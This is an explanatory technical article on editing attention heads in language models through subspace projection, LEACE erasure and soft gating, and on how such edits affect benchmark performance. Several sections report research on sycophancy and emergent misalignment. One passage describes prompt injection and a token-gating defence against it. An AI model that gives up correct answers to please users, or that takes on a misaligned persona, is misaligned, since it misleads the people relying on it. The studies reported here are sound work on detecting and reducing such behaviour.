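# Subspace edits and soft gating inside attention heads: how they differ and what they do to a language model's general abilities

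## What inside an attention head can be edited?

Activation editing changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, usually without retraining it. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, less toxic or biased, and more likely to refuse harmful requests. They can make these edits inside an attention head, a small component that moves information from one position in a text to another. Even a small language model has over a hundred attention heads.

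Subspace edits and soft gating both change an attention head's output. A subspace edit removes or rescales a few chosen directions in that output, while soft gating scales individual coordinates, or the whole output, up or down. Both can change the behaviour an engineer is targeting, but both can also make the model worse at tasks the engineer didn't mean to affect. Comparing them requires some knowledge of what a head computes.

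### One token through one head

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each one. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the running vector the residual stream, and much later work builds on the paper's account of attention heads.

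GPT-2 Small is a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments. According to the configuration in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), it has 12 layers with 12 heads each, a residual stream of 768 numbers per token, and heads that each work with 64 numbers.

Take one head at one token, number $i$, and write vectors as rows. The head first multiplies the residual stream $x_j$ of every token up to and including $i$ by a matrix $W_V$, which turns 768 numbers into 64. The result is that token's value vector, $v_j = x_j W_V$. (A normalisation step comes before this, and the formulas omit it, as Elhage and colleagues do.) The head then averages the value vectors, using attention weights $A_{ij}$ that are never negative and sum to one:

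$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

Suppose the head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first coordinates of their value vectors are 2, −1 and 4. The first coordinate of $z_i$ is then 1.4 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, and the other 63 are computed the same way. Most of the edits discussed here change this vector $z_i$, the head output.

The last step maps the head output $z_i$ back to the size of the residual stream. The layer multiplies $z_i$ by a matrix of 64 rows and 768 columns, the head's block of the output projection $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream. Textbooks usually describe the layer as joining the 12 head outputs into one long vector and multiplying it by the full $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two descriptions are equivalent, because $W_O$ splits into one block per head and the products add up. An edit to one head output therefore leaves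 the other heads in the same layer unchanged, but it can affect later layers, which read the altered residual stream.

GPT-2 also has bias terms, constants that the model adds regardless of input. The value bias is included in $z_i$, so setting the head output to zero deletes it. The output bias belongs to the whole layer, so it remains. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) assigns it to individual heads by dividing it equally among them, which is a bookkeeping convention.

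The attention weights come from a separate calculation. Each head has two further matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, that turn residual-stream vectors into queries and keys. The score for tokens $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, divided by the square root of the head size ($\sqrt{64} = 8$ in GPT-2 Small). A softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The query-key part of the head therefore determines how much weight each token gets, while the value-output part, $W_V$ followed by $W_O$, determines what information the head passes on from those tokens.

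To show how separable the two parts are, Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, each head is a linear map from the tokens it reads to the vector it writes. Everything a head writes, apart from a constant bias, has to pass through 64 numbers, so whatever $z_i$ contains, that output stays within a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream.

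One could also edit the query-key part, for example by lowering the weight a head gives to certain tokens. Editing $z_i$ doesn't change the head's own attention weights, but it can change those of heads in later layers, because they compute their queries and keys from the residual stream, which the edit has changed.

### From a whole layer down to one direction

The coarsest edit changes a layer's attention output as a whole, across all 12 heads. A finer edit changes the output of a single head, which is 64 numbers per token. A still finer edit changes a single channel, which here means one coordinate of a head's output.

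Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, give a helpful way to think about channels. Multiplying a vector by a matrix amounts to a weighted sum of fixed vectors taken from the matrix. For a head output this reads

$$z W_O = \sum_{c=1}^{64} z_c \, w_c$$

where $w_c$ is row $c$ of the head's block of $W_O$. Each channel value $z_c$ sets how much of one fixed 768-number vector the head writes. Turning a channel down means writing less of that vector and the same amount of the other 63.

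A direction in the head output can mix channels, such as equal parts of channels 3 and 17 or a blend of all 64. A channel is the special case of a direction that lies along one coordinate axis. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few chosen directions. A matrix $U$ with 64 rows and one column per direction describes the subspace, and its columns are perpendicular and have length one. These units do not run strictly from coarse to fine, because editing a single direction changes only one number per token but may alter every channel in the head.

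The vocabulary varies between papers. Feng and colleagues call a channel a "dimension" and its weight vector an "atomic unit". *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) calls the 768 coordinates of GPT-2's residual stream "embedding channels". Elhage and colleagues describe the entire residual stream as a communication channel between layers. *Heads of Security* (2026), on defending models against malicious instructions hidden in documents, uses "channel" for a token's trust level, which is trusted, untrusted or template.

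The term "head output" is equally ambiguous. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, work with $z$ as defined above, before the output projection. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, use the term for the 768-number vector after the projection. If an edit multiplies the whole head by one factor, the choice makes no difference, because halving $z$ also halves $zW_O$. The choice matters for finer edits because, for example, coordinate 5 of $z$ does not correspond to coordinate 5 of $zW_O$.

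An edit can target a whole attention head or only some of the channels or directions in its output. Whole heads have been a useful unit of analysis. *HydraHead* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which researchers identified heads with recognisable specialities, such as following syntactic relations, and could delete most of the remaining heads with little loss of quality. But many heads appear to do more than one job. Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. If a head contributes to an unwanted behaviour and also helps the model keep track of names, removing the head removes both contributions. Editing the right few channels or directions might remove only the first, provided that the two jobs occupy different parts of the head's output.

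Finer units are harder to select. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads but 9,216 head channels, and the number of possible directions is unlimited. Researchers have to find the right ones from data, and a poor choice can leave the target behaviour unchanged or affect something else.

A single head may also be the wrong unit to edit. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model (67 million parameters, four layers) into simple pieces and found that the pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. They applied one decomposition method to one small model, so the finding may not hold for larger models. If it does, even a perfectly chosen edit inside one head would affect only part of some behaviours.

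### Adding, removing and rescaling

The survey by Zhang and colleagues distinguishes two ways to edit a chosen unit. The first changes the size of its activation, which includes zeroing, replacing and scaling it. The second adds a vector, called a steering vector, to the activation. A common way to make a steering vector is to average the model's activations over responses that show some attribute, then subtract the average over responses that lack it.

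To see the difference, suppose the head's output contains 3 units of a certain direction at one token and none at another.

| Edit to the direction | First token (3 units) | Second token (0 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | 0 | 0 |
| Rescale it by 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Add a steering vector of 2 units | 5 | 2 |

Removing or rescaling a direction changes an activation in proportion to its existing component along that direction, so neither edit affects the second token, where that component is zero. The steering vector shifts both tokens equally, whether or not the direction was present. This gives some reason to expect removal and rescaling to disturb unrelated text less, but that is far from guaranteed, since the model may use the same direction for something else in unrelated text.

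Zero is not always a neutral value. If a head outputs a value of about 3 at every token, later layers were trained with that constant present, and removing it gives them inputs unlike those in training. Some researchers therefore replace an activation with its average over many inputs instead of with zero.

A method's name is a poor guide to the operation it performs. The paper by Feng and colleagues has "steering" in its title, but its method replaces a selected channel value $x_i$ with $x_i + \gamma_i x_i$, which is rescaling by a factor of $1 + \gamma_i$. Scaling factors need not lie between 0 and 1. *Head Pursuit* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, multiplies the outputs of selected heads by −1 and compares the result with doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

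An engineer can make some of these edits in two places. A run-time edit intercepts $z$ while the model is working and changes it before the output projection. A weight edit changes the stored matrices once, and the model then runs as usual. For many edits the two give identical results. If the edit multiplies $z$ by a fixed matrix $M$, then

$$(zM)W_O = z(MW_O)$$

and storing $MW_O$ in place of $W_O$ has the same effect as intervening at every token. Multiplying channel 5 by 0.3, for example, is the same as multiplying row 5 of the head's block by 0.3. A constant steering vector $v$ can go into the weights as well, as an extra bias of $vW_O$. What resists this treatment is an edit that depends on the input, such as a gate whose value the model computes afresh for each prompt, or one that applies at some tokens and not at others.

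*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns a steering vector into a weight edit in a different way. It gives each selected head's output projection a rank-one update, which changes what the head writes along one direction only, by an amount that depends on one measurement of the head's output. Here the direction is that of the steering vector, and the measurement is proportional to how much the head was already writing along it. The update therefore multiplies the head's existing contribution along that direction by a fixed factor, instead of adding the vector as other researchers would. Heads whose average contribution lines up only weakly with the steering direction get no update.

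Sun and colleagues favor editing weights partly for engineering reasons. Software for running models fast is generally built for a fixed sequence of computations, and they argue that intervening in the middle of that sequence complicates deployment. Editing the weights leaves the sequence unchanged and adds no computation per token. But an operator can switch off a run-time edit or set its strength for each request, while a weight edit applies to every user of that copy of the model.

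### What "general capability" refers to

An edit's target effect is the change in behaviour it is supposed to produce. General capability is how well the model performs at everything the edit was not supposed to change, including knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and writing fluent text. No single test covers all of these, so researchers use several.

The most common check of general abilities is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from the sciences, humanities and social sciences. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Perplexity is easier to compute and needs no exam questions. It measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A jump in perplexity after an edit suggests that the edit has weakened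 the model's grasp of ordinary language.

IFEval tests instruction following with requests that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. Other tests use a second language model as judge. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses two of these, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn conversations, which the judge scores from 1 to 10. In the study's version of AlpacaEval, the judge compares the steered model's answers with those of the same model without steering, so a win rate below 50% indicates harm.

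Researchers have not agreed on a standard set of tests for general abilities. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tests task performance with SuperGLUE (language understanding), MMLU, MATH (competition mathematics) and IFEval, and has a judge rate whether each answer is relevant to its instruction. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) uses RACE (reading comprehension), MMLU, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. MMLU is the only test they share. Researchers who claim that an edit "preserves general capability" therefore need to name the test they used, because a model can keep its exam score and still get worse at following instructions.

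## How does projecting out or rescaling a subspace work?

A subspace edit splits a head output into two parts, one that lies in a chosen subspace and one perpendicular to it. It changes the size of the first part and leaves the second alone. With the head output $z$ as a row vector, the edit is

$$z' = z - (1-s)(z-m)UU^\top$$

Each column of $U$ is one of the chosen directions, $s$ is the scaling factor, and $m$ is a reference point, usually zero or the head's average output over many inputs. Multiplying $z-m$ by $U$ gives one number per direction, which is how far the output $z$ lies from $m$ along that direction. Multiplying by $U^\top$ turns those numbers back into a vector of the head's full size, and the edit subtracts a fraction $1-s$ of that vector from $z$.

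In a toy head with four channels, a single direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), and $m = 0$, an output of (5, 2.5, 1, −2) has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5 along the direction. The part of the output in the subspace is therefore (3, 4, 0, 0).

| $s$ | Effect | Edited output | Component along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Projects the direction out | (2, −1.5, 1, −2) | 0 |
| 0.5 | Weakens it | (3.5, 0.5, 1, −2) | 2.5 |
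| 1 | No change | (5, 2.5, 1, −2) | 5 |
| 2 | Amplifies it | (8, 6.5, 1, −2) | 10 |

Projecting out shortens the vector overall, but it can flip the sign of a single channel, as it does here to channel 2. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses $s = -1$, which reflects the vector, to replace a concept with its opposite.

The reference point $m$ determines whether the edit also removes the head's average output along the direction. If the head's current output has a component of 5 along the direction and its average output has a component of 4, projecting out with $m$ set to the average removes 1 unit, while $m = 0$ removes all 5.

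### Storing the edit in the weights

When $m = 0$, the edit multiplies $z$ by the fixed matrix $I-(1-s)UU^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Like any such edit, it can go into the head's block of the output projection:

$$W_O' = (I-(1-s)UU^\top)W_O$$

A nonzero $m$ only adds the constant vector $(1-s)\,mUU^\top W_O$, which can go into the layer's output bias.

Projecting out $k$ directions leaves a 64-channel head with at most $64-k$ output dimensions, and the edited matrix doesn't contain the information needed to restore what was removed. Rescaling a subspace by a nonzero factor $s$ is reversible, because rescaling the same subspace by $1/s$ restores the original weights.

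### Finding the directions

The formula works for any $U$, so the main task is choosing one. The simplest method, also used to produce steering vectors, is to subtract the head's average output on texts without an attribute from its average output on texts with it. Scaling this difference of class means to length one gives a single direction.

A single difference of class means can miss a behaviour that takes several forms. In that case, researchers build pairs of inputs that differ only in the attribute, record the difference in activations for each pair, and stack the differences into a matrix. They then use a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the matrix to find the directions along which the differences are largest, and keep the first few. These directions are the principal components if the researchers subtract the average difference beforehand. Without that step, the first direction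 usually lies close to the difference of class means.

The quality of the pairs matters a great deal. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a model generate a response and then process it under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the same speaker as carefully cautious. Both passes used the same response tokens, so the difference in activations reflected the model's representation of the speaker. The first four singular vectors gave a four-dimensional "persona" subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated domains and measured an average overlap of 0.513 between the resulting subspaces, on a scale where random subspaces would score about 0.0008 and identical ones 1.

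A third option is a linear probe, a simple classifier (usually logistic regression) that predicts the attribute from the activation. Its weight vector serves as the direction. The probe's accuracy on held-out examples also shows which heads carry the information before any editing. Projecting out the weight vector stops that probe from predicting the attribute, but a new probe can often still predict it from the remaining directions, so the removal may be incomplete.

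Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) deals with this by training a probe, projecting out its direction and repeating. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) ran 20 rounds of INLP to remove part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from BERT, an older language model. INLP removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for their own method, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by guessing the most common class.

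The fourth method, SVD, needs no text. It expresses a weight matrix as a sum of terms, each of which takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. The terms with the largest singular values show what the matrix transmits most strongly, which may not be what matters for a given behaviour. In an attention head, multiplying $W_V$ by an invertible matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse changes the singular vectors of $W_O$, even though the head's output is unchanged. The singular vectors of the product $W_VW_O$ stay the same.

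In an earlier study, *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) used combined matrices of this kind. They trained a small transformer with two attention layers of one head each to copy repeated sequences. During training, they compared the ten strongest directions that the first head wrote with the ten strongest that the second head's query-key matrix read. The two sets aligned abruptly when the model began to copy sequences unlike those it had trained on. Their experiments on pretrained models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters, suggested that early and late layers in those models also pass information through a shared subspace.

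Song and colleagues also projected the query-key matrices of selected heads onto the shared subspace or away from it. If the columns of $V$ form an orthonormal basis for the subspace, multiplying a query-key matrix by $VV^\top$ keeps only the part that acts on the subspace, and multiplying by $I-VV^\top$ removes that part. The algebra is the same as for an edit to $z$, but this edit changes the head's attention weights.

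### What LEACE guarantees

The methods above find directions associated with an attribute, but most don't guarantee that removing those directions removes the attribute. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) comes with a proof of removal for linear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues showed that linear classifiers can learn nothing about an attribute from activations exactly when every class has the same average activation. A linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average activation, so if those averages are the same, the classifier can't do better on average than a constant guess.

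For two classes, projecting out the difference of class means is enough to make the averages equal. Many other edits do so as well, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared change. Write $\delta$ for the difference of class means and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the head output, which records how much each channel varies and how the channels vary together. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the LEACE formula for two classes simplifies to

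$$z' = z - \frac{(z-m)\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta^\top}{\delta\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta^\top}\;\delta$$

where $m$ is the average head output. Replacing $\Sigma^{-1}$ with the identity matrix gives the ordinary projection. Both edits subtract a multiple of $\delta$, but they choose the multiple differently.

Suppose a head has two channels with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the attribute shifts the average of channel 1 only. An ordinary projection sets channel 1 to zero. LEACE sets it to 0.8 times channel 2, the best linear estimate of channel 1 from channel 2. Both edits prevent linear classifiers from detecting the attribute, but the average squared change is 1 for the projection and 0.36 for LEACE.

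Gaintseva and colleagues proved that the two edits are the same when the activations have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Activations in real heads can be far from that. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) found in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* that a single direction accounted for around half of a head's variance in the early layers of image models and around a tenth in the late layers. If a 64-channel head varied equally in all directions, each would account for 1.6%. An ordinary projection therefore probably changes head outputs more than it needs to.

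LEACE is an oblique projection, so it doesn't fit the $UU^\top$ formula exactly. It still multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, so an engineer can store it in the weights the same way.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If a channel stays near 0 when an attribute is absent and goes to +3 or −3 equally often when it is present, the class averages are equal and LEACE removes nothing. The model's later layers are nonlinear, so they could still detect the attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even for linear scores, the guarantee doesn't extend to AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A few extreme values can make two groups' averages equal while most members of one group still score higher.

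LEACE erases the attribute from the activations it was fitted to, but the erasure may be incomplete on other text, where average activations may differ. Erasing the attribute from one head also leaves any copies in other heads and in the residual stream. To erase an attribute throughout a model, Belrose and colleagues had to work through the layers in order, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits had changed.

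They used this procedure to measure how much the removal method affects general language ability. They removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models, then measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, in bits per byte (lower is better). They compared the procedure with SAL, an older method that also removes all linear information about a concept but ignores correlations between features, and with a projection that removed a random subspace of the same size.

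| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |

LEACE and SAL remove the same linear information, so the difference in loss between them reflects damage to other information. On LLaMA 7B the difference is about 1.5 bits per byte, which is larger than the increase LEACE causes. Even a small edit can do severe damage when the model depends on the concept being removed. Predicting tokens from their overall frequency alone gives a loss of 2.66 bits per byte on Pythia's data, and the Pythia model did worse than that after LEACE. The concept removed here, part of speech, is an extreme case because nearly every sentence depends on it, and the edits covered every layer. A subspace edit to a few heads should do much less harm.

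Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between its hit rates for men and women shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. After they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158.

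### How many directions to remove

The rank of the edit is the number of columns in $U$. If the rank is too low, the behaviour persists along directions the edit leaves in place, and if it is too high, the edit starts to remove content that the model needs for other tasks.

To remove linear information, LEACE needs at most one direction for a two-class attribute and at most 17 for the 18 part-of-speech tags. It is harder to work out which directions to remove for a behaviour. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines several forms of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users even when they are wrong. Adding activity along eight principal directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for one form and 86% for another, but removing the directions from sycophantic runs changed the behaviour by less than 7%. The paper attributes this to redundancy, meaning that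 the model also carries the same signal elsewhere. A behaviour therefore doesn't always need the directions that can produce it, and a test that only adds directions can't show whether it does.

The clearest measurements of the trade-off come from models that describe images. In *Beyond Global Editing*, Cheraghian, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop such models from mentioning objects that aren't in the picture. They paired each image with a faithful caption and one containing invented details, computed the differences between the model's hidden states for the two captions, clustered similar differences, and used SVD to extract a subspace from each cluster. For every new image, their method weights the subspaces by apparent relevance and partly removes each one. They varied the number of basis vectors for LLaVA-1.5, an open model.

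| Basis vectors | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object (%) | 16.2 | 15.2 | 14.6 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| BLEU | 15.6 | 15.5 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 12.7 |

BLEU measures how closely the captions match reference captions, and higher scores mean a closer match. The unedited model produced invented objects in 20.4% of captions and had a BLEU score of 15.7. Editing one direction gave almost half of the largest reduction in invented objects in the table, and editing up to four barely lowered BLEU. From eight directions onwards, each further reduction came with a lower BLEU score. Cheraghian and colleagues chose four as the best compromise.

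A similar trade-off seems likely to hold for heads, but four basis vectors probably won't be the right number. The researchers settled on 8 for one of the other models and 32 for another. They also edited whole hidden states, which have thousands of dimensions, and used seven subspaces for LLaVA-1.5, so an edit could change up to 28 directions. In a head with 64 channels, four directions make up a sixteenth of the space. BLEU on image captions is also a poor measure of knowledge or reasoning.

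Variance doesn't give an obvious cut-off for the rank either. Basile and colleagues found that covering 99% of a head's variance in OpenCLIP-L, an image model, took an average of 33 principal components in the first layer but about 60 from the tenth layer onwards, nearly the full size of the head. So in late layers, no small set of directions captures almost everything a head does. Researchers have to choose the rank by measuring the behaviour and the side effects.

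### What researchers have edited so far

Of the studies here, the one by Basile and colleagues comes closest to rescaling a subspace inside individual heads. Their method, ResiDual, finds the principal components of what each unit of an image model, such as a single attention head, adds to the residual stream, and gives each component its own factor. In the formula, this replaces the single factor $s$ with one factor per column of $U$. Learned masks on the singular directions of weight matrices use the same idea.

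ResiDual edits the vector after the output projection $W_O$. For a single head, this is still equivalent to a fixed linear edit of $z$, because the head's entire output is $z$ multiplied by $W_O$. But $W_O$ stretches some directions more than others, so perpendicular directions in the output generally don't correspond to perpendicular directions in $z$. The equivalent edit of $z$ is therefore usually oblique, like LEACE's.

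Basile and colleagues tested ResiDual on image classification with 70 combinations of seven models and ten datasets. They report about the same accuracy as fine-tuning while learning up to 10,000 times fewer parameters. This is good evidence that adjusting a head's existing directions can improve performance on a chosen task, but weak evidence about general capability in language models, because the tests only involved classifying images.

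Training a language model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at every step of such training, the share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same rank had no effect, so the result depends on which directions are removed. Adding the subspace's activity to the original model, which had no harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

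The edited model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, and Nadaf measured losses in capability from the interventions that worked. But the average coherence score of the answers rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100, so the model was still giving coherent answers. All the results come from one model.

Editing the weights turned out much less effective. To remove a subspace from the whole residual stream this way, an engineer has to project it out of every matrix that writes there, which means the token embeddings, every head's block of $W_O$ and the output matrices of the MLPs, the layer components that process each token separately. The formula for each head is

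$$W_O' = W_O(I-VV^\top)$$

where $V$ holds directions in the residual stream, so the projection now stands on the right of $W_O$. Nadaf tried three weight edits after the harmful training, and the misaligned disposition survived all of them, with about 97% of the signal that carried it re-forming inside the cleared subspace in one case. Applying the projection to the weight updates during training made no difference either (26.6% against 26.7%). Changing what a model can represent while it learns is evidently a different intervention from changing its weights afterwards, even when both use the same subspace.

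Weight edits have done better against sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël used SVD to find the strongest direction of a single MLP weight matrix in each of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In ten of them, shrinking that direction reduced how often the model sided with a mistaken user in a forced choice. Noël's companion paper, *Belief Without Justification*, reports reductions of 31 to 77 percentage points. Amplifying the direction made the models more sycophantic by 18 points on neutral inputs. The edit failed in the eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose sycophancy was spread over many directions.

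Shrinking the direction aggressively harmed other abilities, and the harm was not simply proportional to the strength of the edit. Noël proposes a safe limit on the shrinking that engineers can calculate from the weights alone. On one small model, Gemma-4-E2B-it, the edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning, but this was the best case among eleven models.

The algebra carries over to attention heads directly. If $p_1$ is the first left singular vector of a head's block $W_O$, as a column, multiplying the largest singular value by $s$ gives

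$$(I-(1-s)\,p_1p_1^\top)W_O$$

which is the weight form of the subspace edit with $U = p_1$ and $m = 0$. The empirical finding may not carry over. An MLP matrix serves a whole layer, while a head's block handles 64 numbers, and nothing in Noël's results shows that the strongest direction of any head controls sycophancy.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that heads carry the relevant information. The researchers asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, then expressed mild doubt about their answers. They trained linear probes to detect when a model would abandon a correct answer, and found the signal concentrated in a few heads in the middle layers. They then pushed the activations of those heads away from the sycophantic direction.

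| Intervention | Gemma-3: correct answers abandoned (%) | Llama 3.2: correct answers abandoned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction, heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction, MLPs | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Intervening on the residual stream worked poorly here even though probes on it reached 99.6% accuracy in Gemma-3, so a direction can predict a behaviour almost perfectly and still be poor for changing it. The weak results for MLPs seem to conflict with Noël's, but Noël shrank a direction in the weights, while Genadi and colleagues added a vector to the activations, and the two studies measured sycophancy differently. The random direction alone also changed Llama's rate by 9 points, so part of Llama's improvement may have little to do with the probe.

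Accuracy on the first answer, before any challenge, barely changed (from 52.4% to 54.8% on Gemma-3 and from 51.8% to 51.2% on Llama 3.2). Genadi and colleagues also used MMLU questions, but to test how often the models gave in when challenged, so the MMLU results don't measure whether the models kept their knowledge after the edit.

These results come from steering, so they do not show what projecting out the same direction would do. Strong enough steering can reverse the sign of a head's output along that direction, while projecting out with $m = 0$ only brings it to zero, so projecting out might produce smaller reductions than those in the table.

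## How does soft gating of heads and channels work?

Soft gating multiplies each channel of a head output by its own factor. If $g$ lists the factors, one per channel, the edit is

$$z' = z\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(g)$ is a matrix with the factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Channel $c$ becomes $g_c z_c$, so its new value depends only on its old value and its factor. A whole-head gate is the special case in which all the factors are equal. For the toy head output used earlier, (5, 2.5, 1, −2), the two kinds of gate work like this:

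| Gate | Factors | Edited output |
|---|---|---|
| Channel gate | (1, 0.2, 1, 0.5) | (5, 0.5, 1, −1) |
| Whole-head gate | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 1.25, 0.5, −1) |

Factors between 0 and 1 weaken a channel, which is what "soft" usually implies. But some of the best-known methods make strong edits, using factors above 1 or below 0.

### Static and conditional gates

A static gate has the same factors for every input, so it can be folded into $W_O$ like any other fixed rescaling, by multiplying row $c$ of the head's block by $g_c$. Multiplying column $c$ of $W_V$ (and the matching value bias, if there is one) by $g_c$ gives the same result, because the head only averages value vectors. But in many recent models several heads share one value matrix, so changing it would affect all of them.

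A conditional gate computes its factors from the current input. A simple version is

$$g(x) = \sigma(x \cdot w + b)$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at the current token, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose this whole-head gate equals 1 on ordinary text and 0.1 on a harmful request. The stored matrix would have to be $W_O$ in the first case and $0.1\,W_O$ in the second, and no single matrix is both. The model therefore has to compute the gate as an extra step. Some models learn gates like this during their original training, but engineers can also add them later.

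A conditional gate can stay open on unrelated text and leave it unchanged, but only if it recognises the right inputs. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built detectors for prompts in which a model has to look up a website's domain name or IP address. Detectors that read the full output of a few heads still worked on a new dataset, with an AUROC of at least 0.971 in all five models, while those that read a single channel did worse than chance in three. The researchers didn't connect the detectors to gates, but the result suggests that a conditional gate should read more than one channel.

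A gate can also act earlier, on the attention weights. It then has one factor per token instead of one per channel:

$$z_i' = \sum_j g_j A_{ij} v_j$$

This could help against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. Setting $g_j$ to 0 for every token of an untrusted document stops the head from passing on anything from it, while the head can still pass on information from the user's request. This requires knowing which tokens are untrusted, which is the kind of information the trust levels in *Heads of Security* provide. Since untrusted tokens appear in different places in different prompts, this gate is conditional and can't go into the weights.

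### How researchers learn the factors

Setting gates by hand is impractical for a model with thousands of channels, so researchers usually learn them from examples. They freeze the model's weights and adjust only the gates, by gradient descent, to minimise

$$L(g) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, g) + \lambda R(g)$$

The first term is the task loss, which is low when the gated model gives the correct text $y$ a high probability. The second is a penalty on open gates, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, training would leave a gate that makes no difference to the task near its starting value.

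Researchers often want each gate to end up either open or closed. Gradient descent can't learn an on/off switch directly, because it works by making small changes and a switch has no intermediate positions. Researchers usually train a smooth substitute instead.

The simplest substitute is a sigmoid gate, $g = \sigma(a)$, where $a$ is the learned number. It is easy to train, but it never reaches exactly 0 or 1 and may settle at an intermediate value.

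A Gumbel-sigmoid gate adds random noise during training:

$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{a + \log u - \log(1-u)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $u$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. With $a = 0$ and $u = 0.7$, the gate is 0.70 at a temperature of 1 and 0.9998 at a temperature of 0.1. At low temperatures nearly every draw is close to 0 or 1, so the model trains with nearly on/off gates, but the formula is still smooth enough for gradient descent.

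A hard-concrete gate goes one step further. It stretches the Gumbel-sigmoid value to a slightly wider range, typically −0.1 to 1.1, and then clips it back to the range from 0 to 1. Some draws now land on exactly 0 or exactly 1. With $a = 0$ and a temperature of 2/3, each happens about 17% of the time. There is also an exact formula for the probability that a gate is not zero, so researchers can penalise the expected number of open gates:

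$$R = \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

An expected-$L_0$ penalty depends on how many gates are expected to be nonzero, so a gate at 0.3 adds as much to it as a gate at 1. An $L_1$ penalty adds up the sizes of the gates, so it also shrinks the ones that stay open.

Researchers first used head gates to make models smaller. In 2019, Michel and colleagues showed that they could delete many attention heads with little loss in performance, and Voita and colleagues trained hard-concrete gates to choose which heads to delete. Most of this early work used small, specially trained transformers or relatives of BERT.

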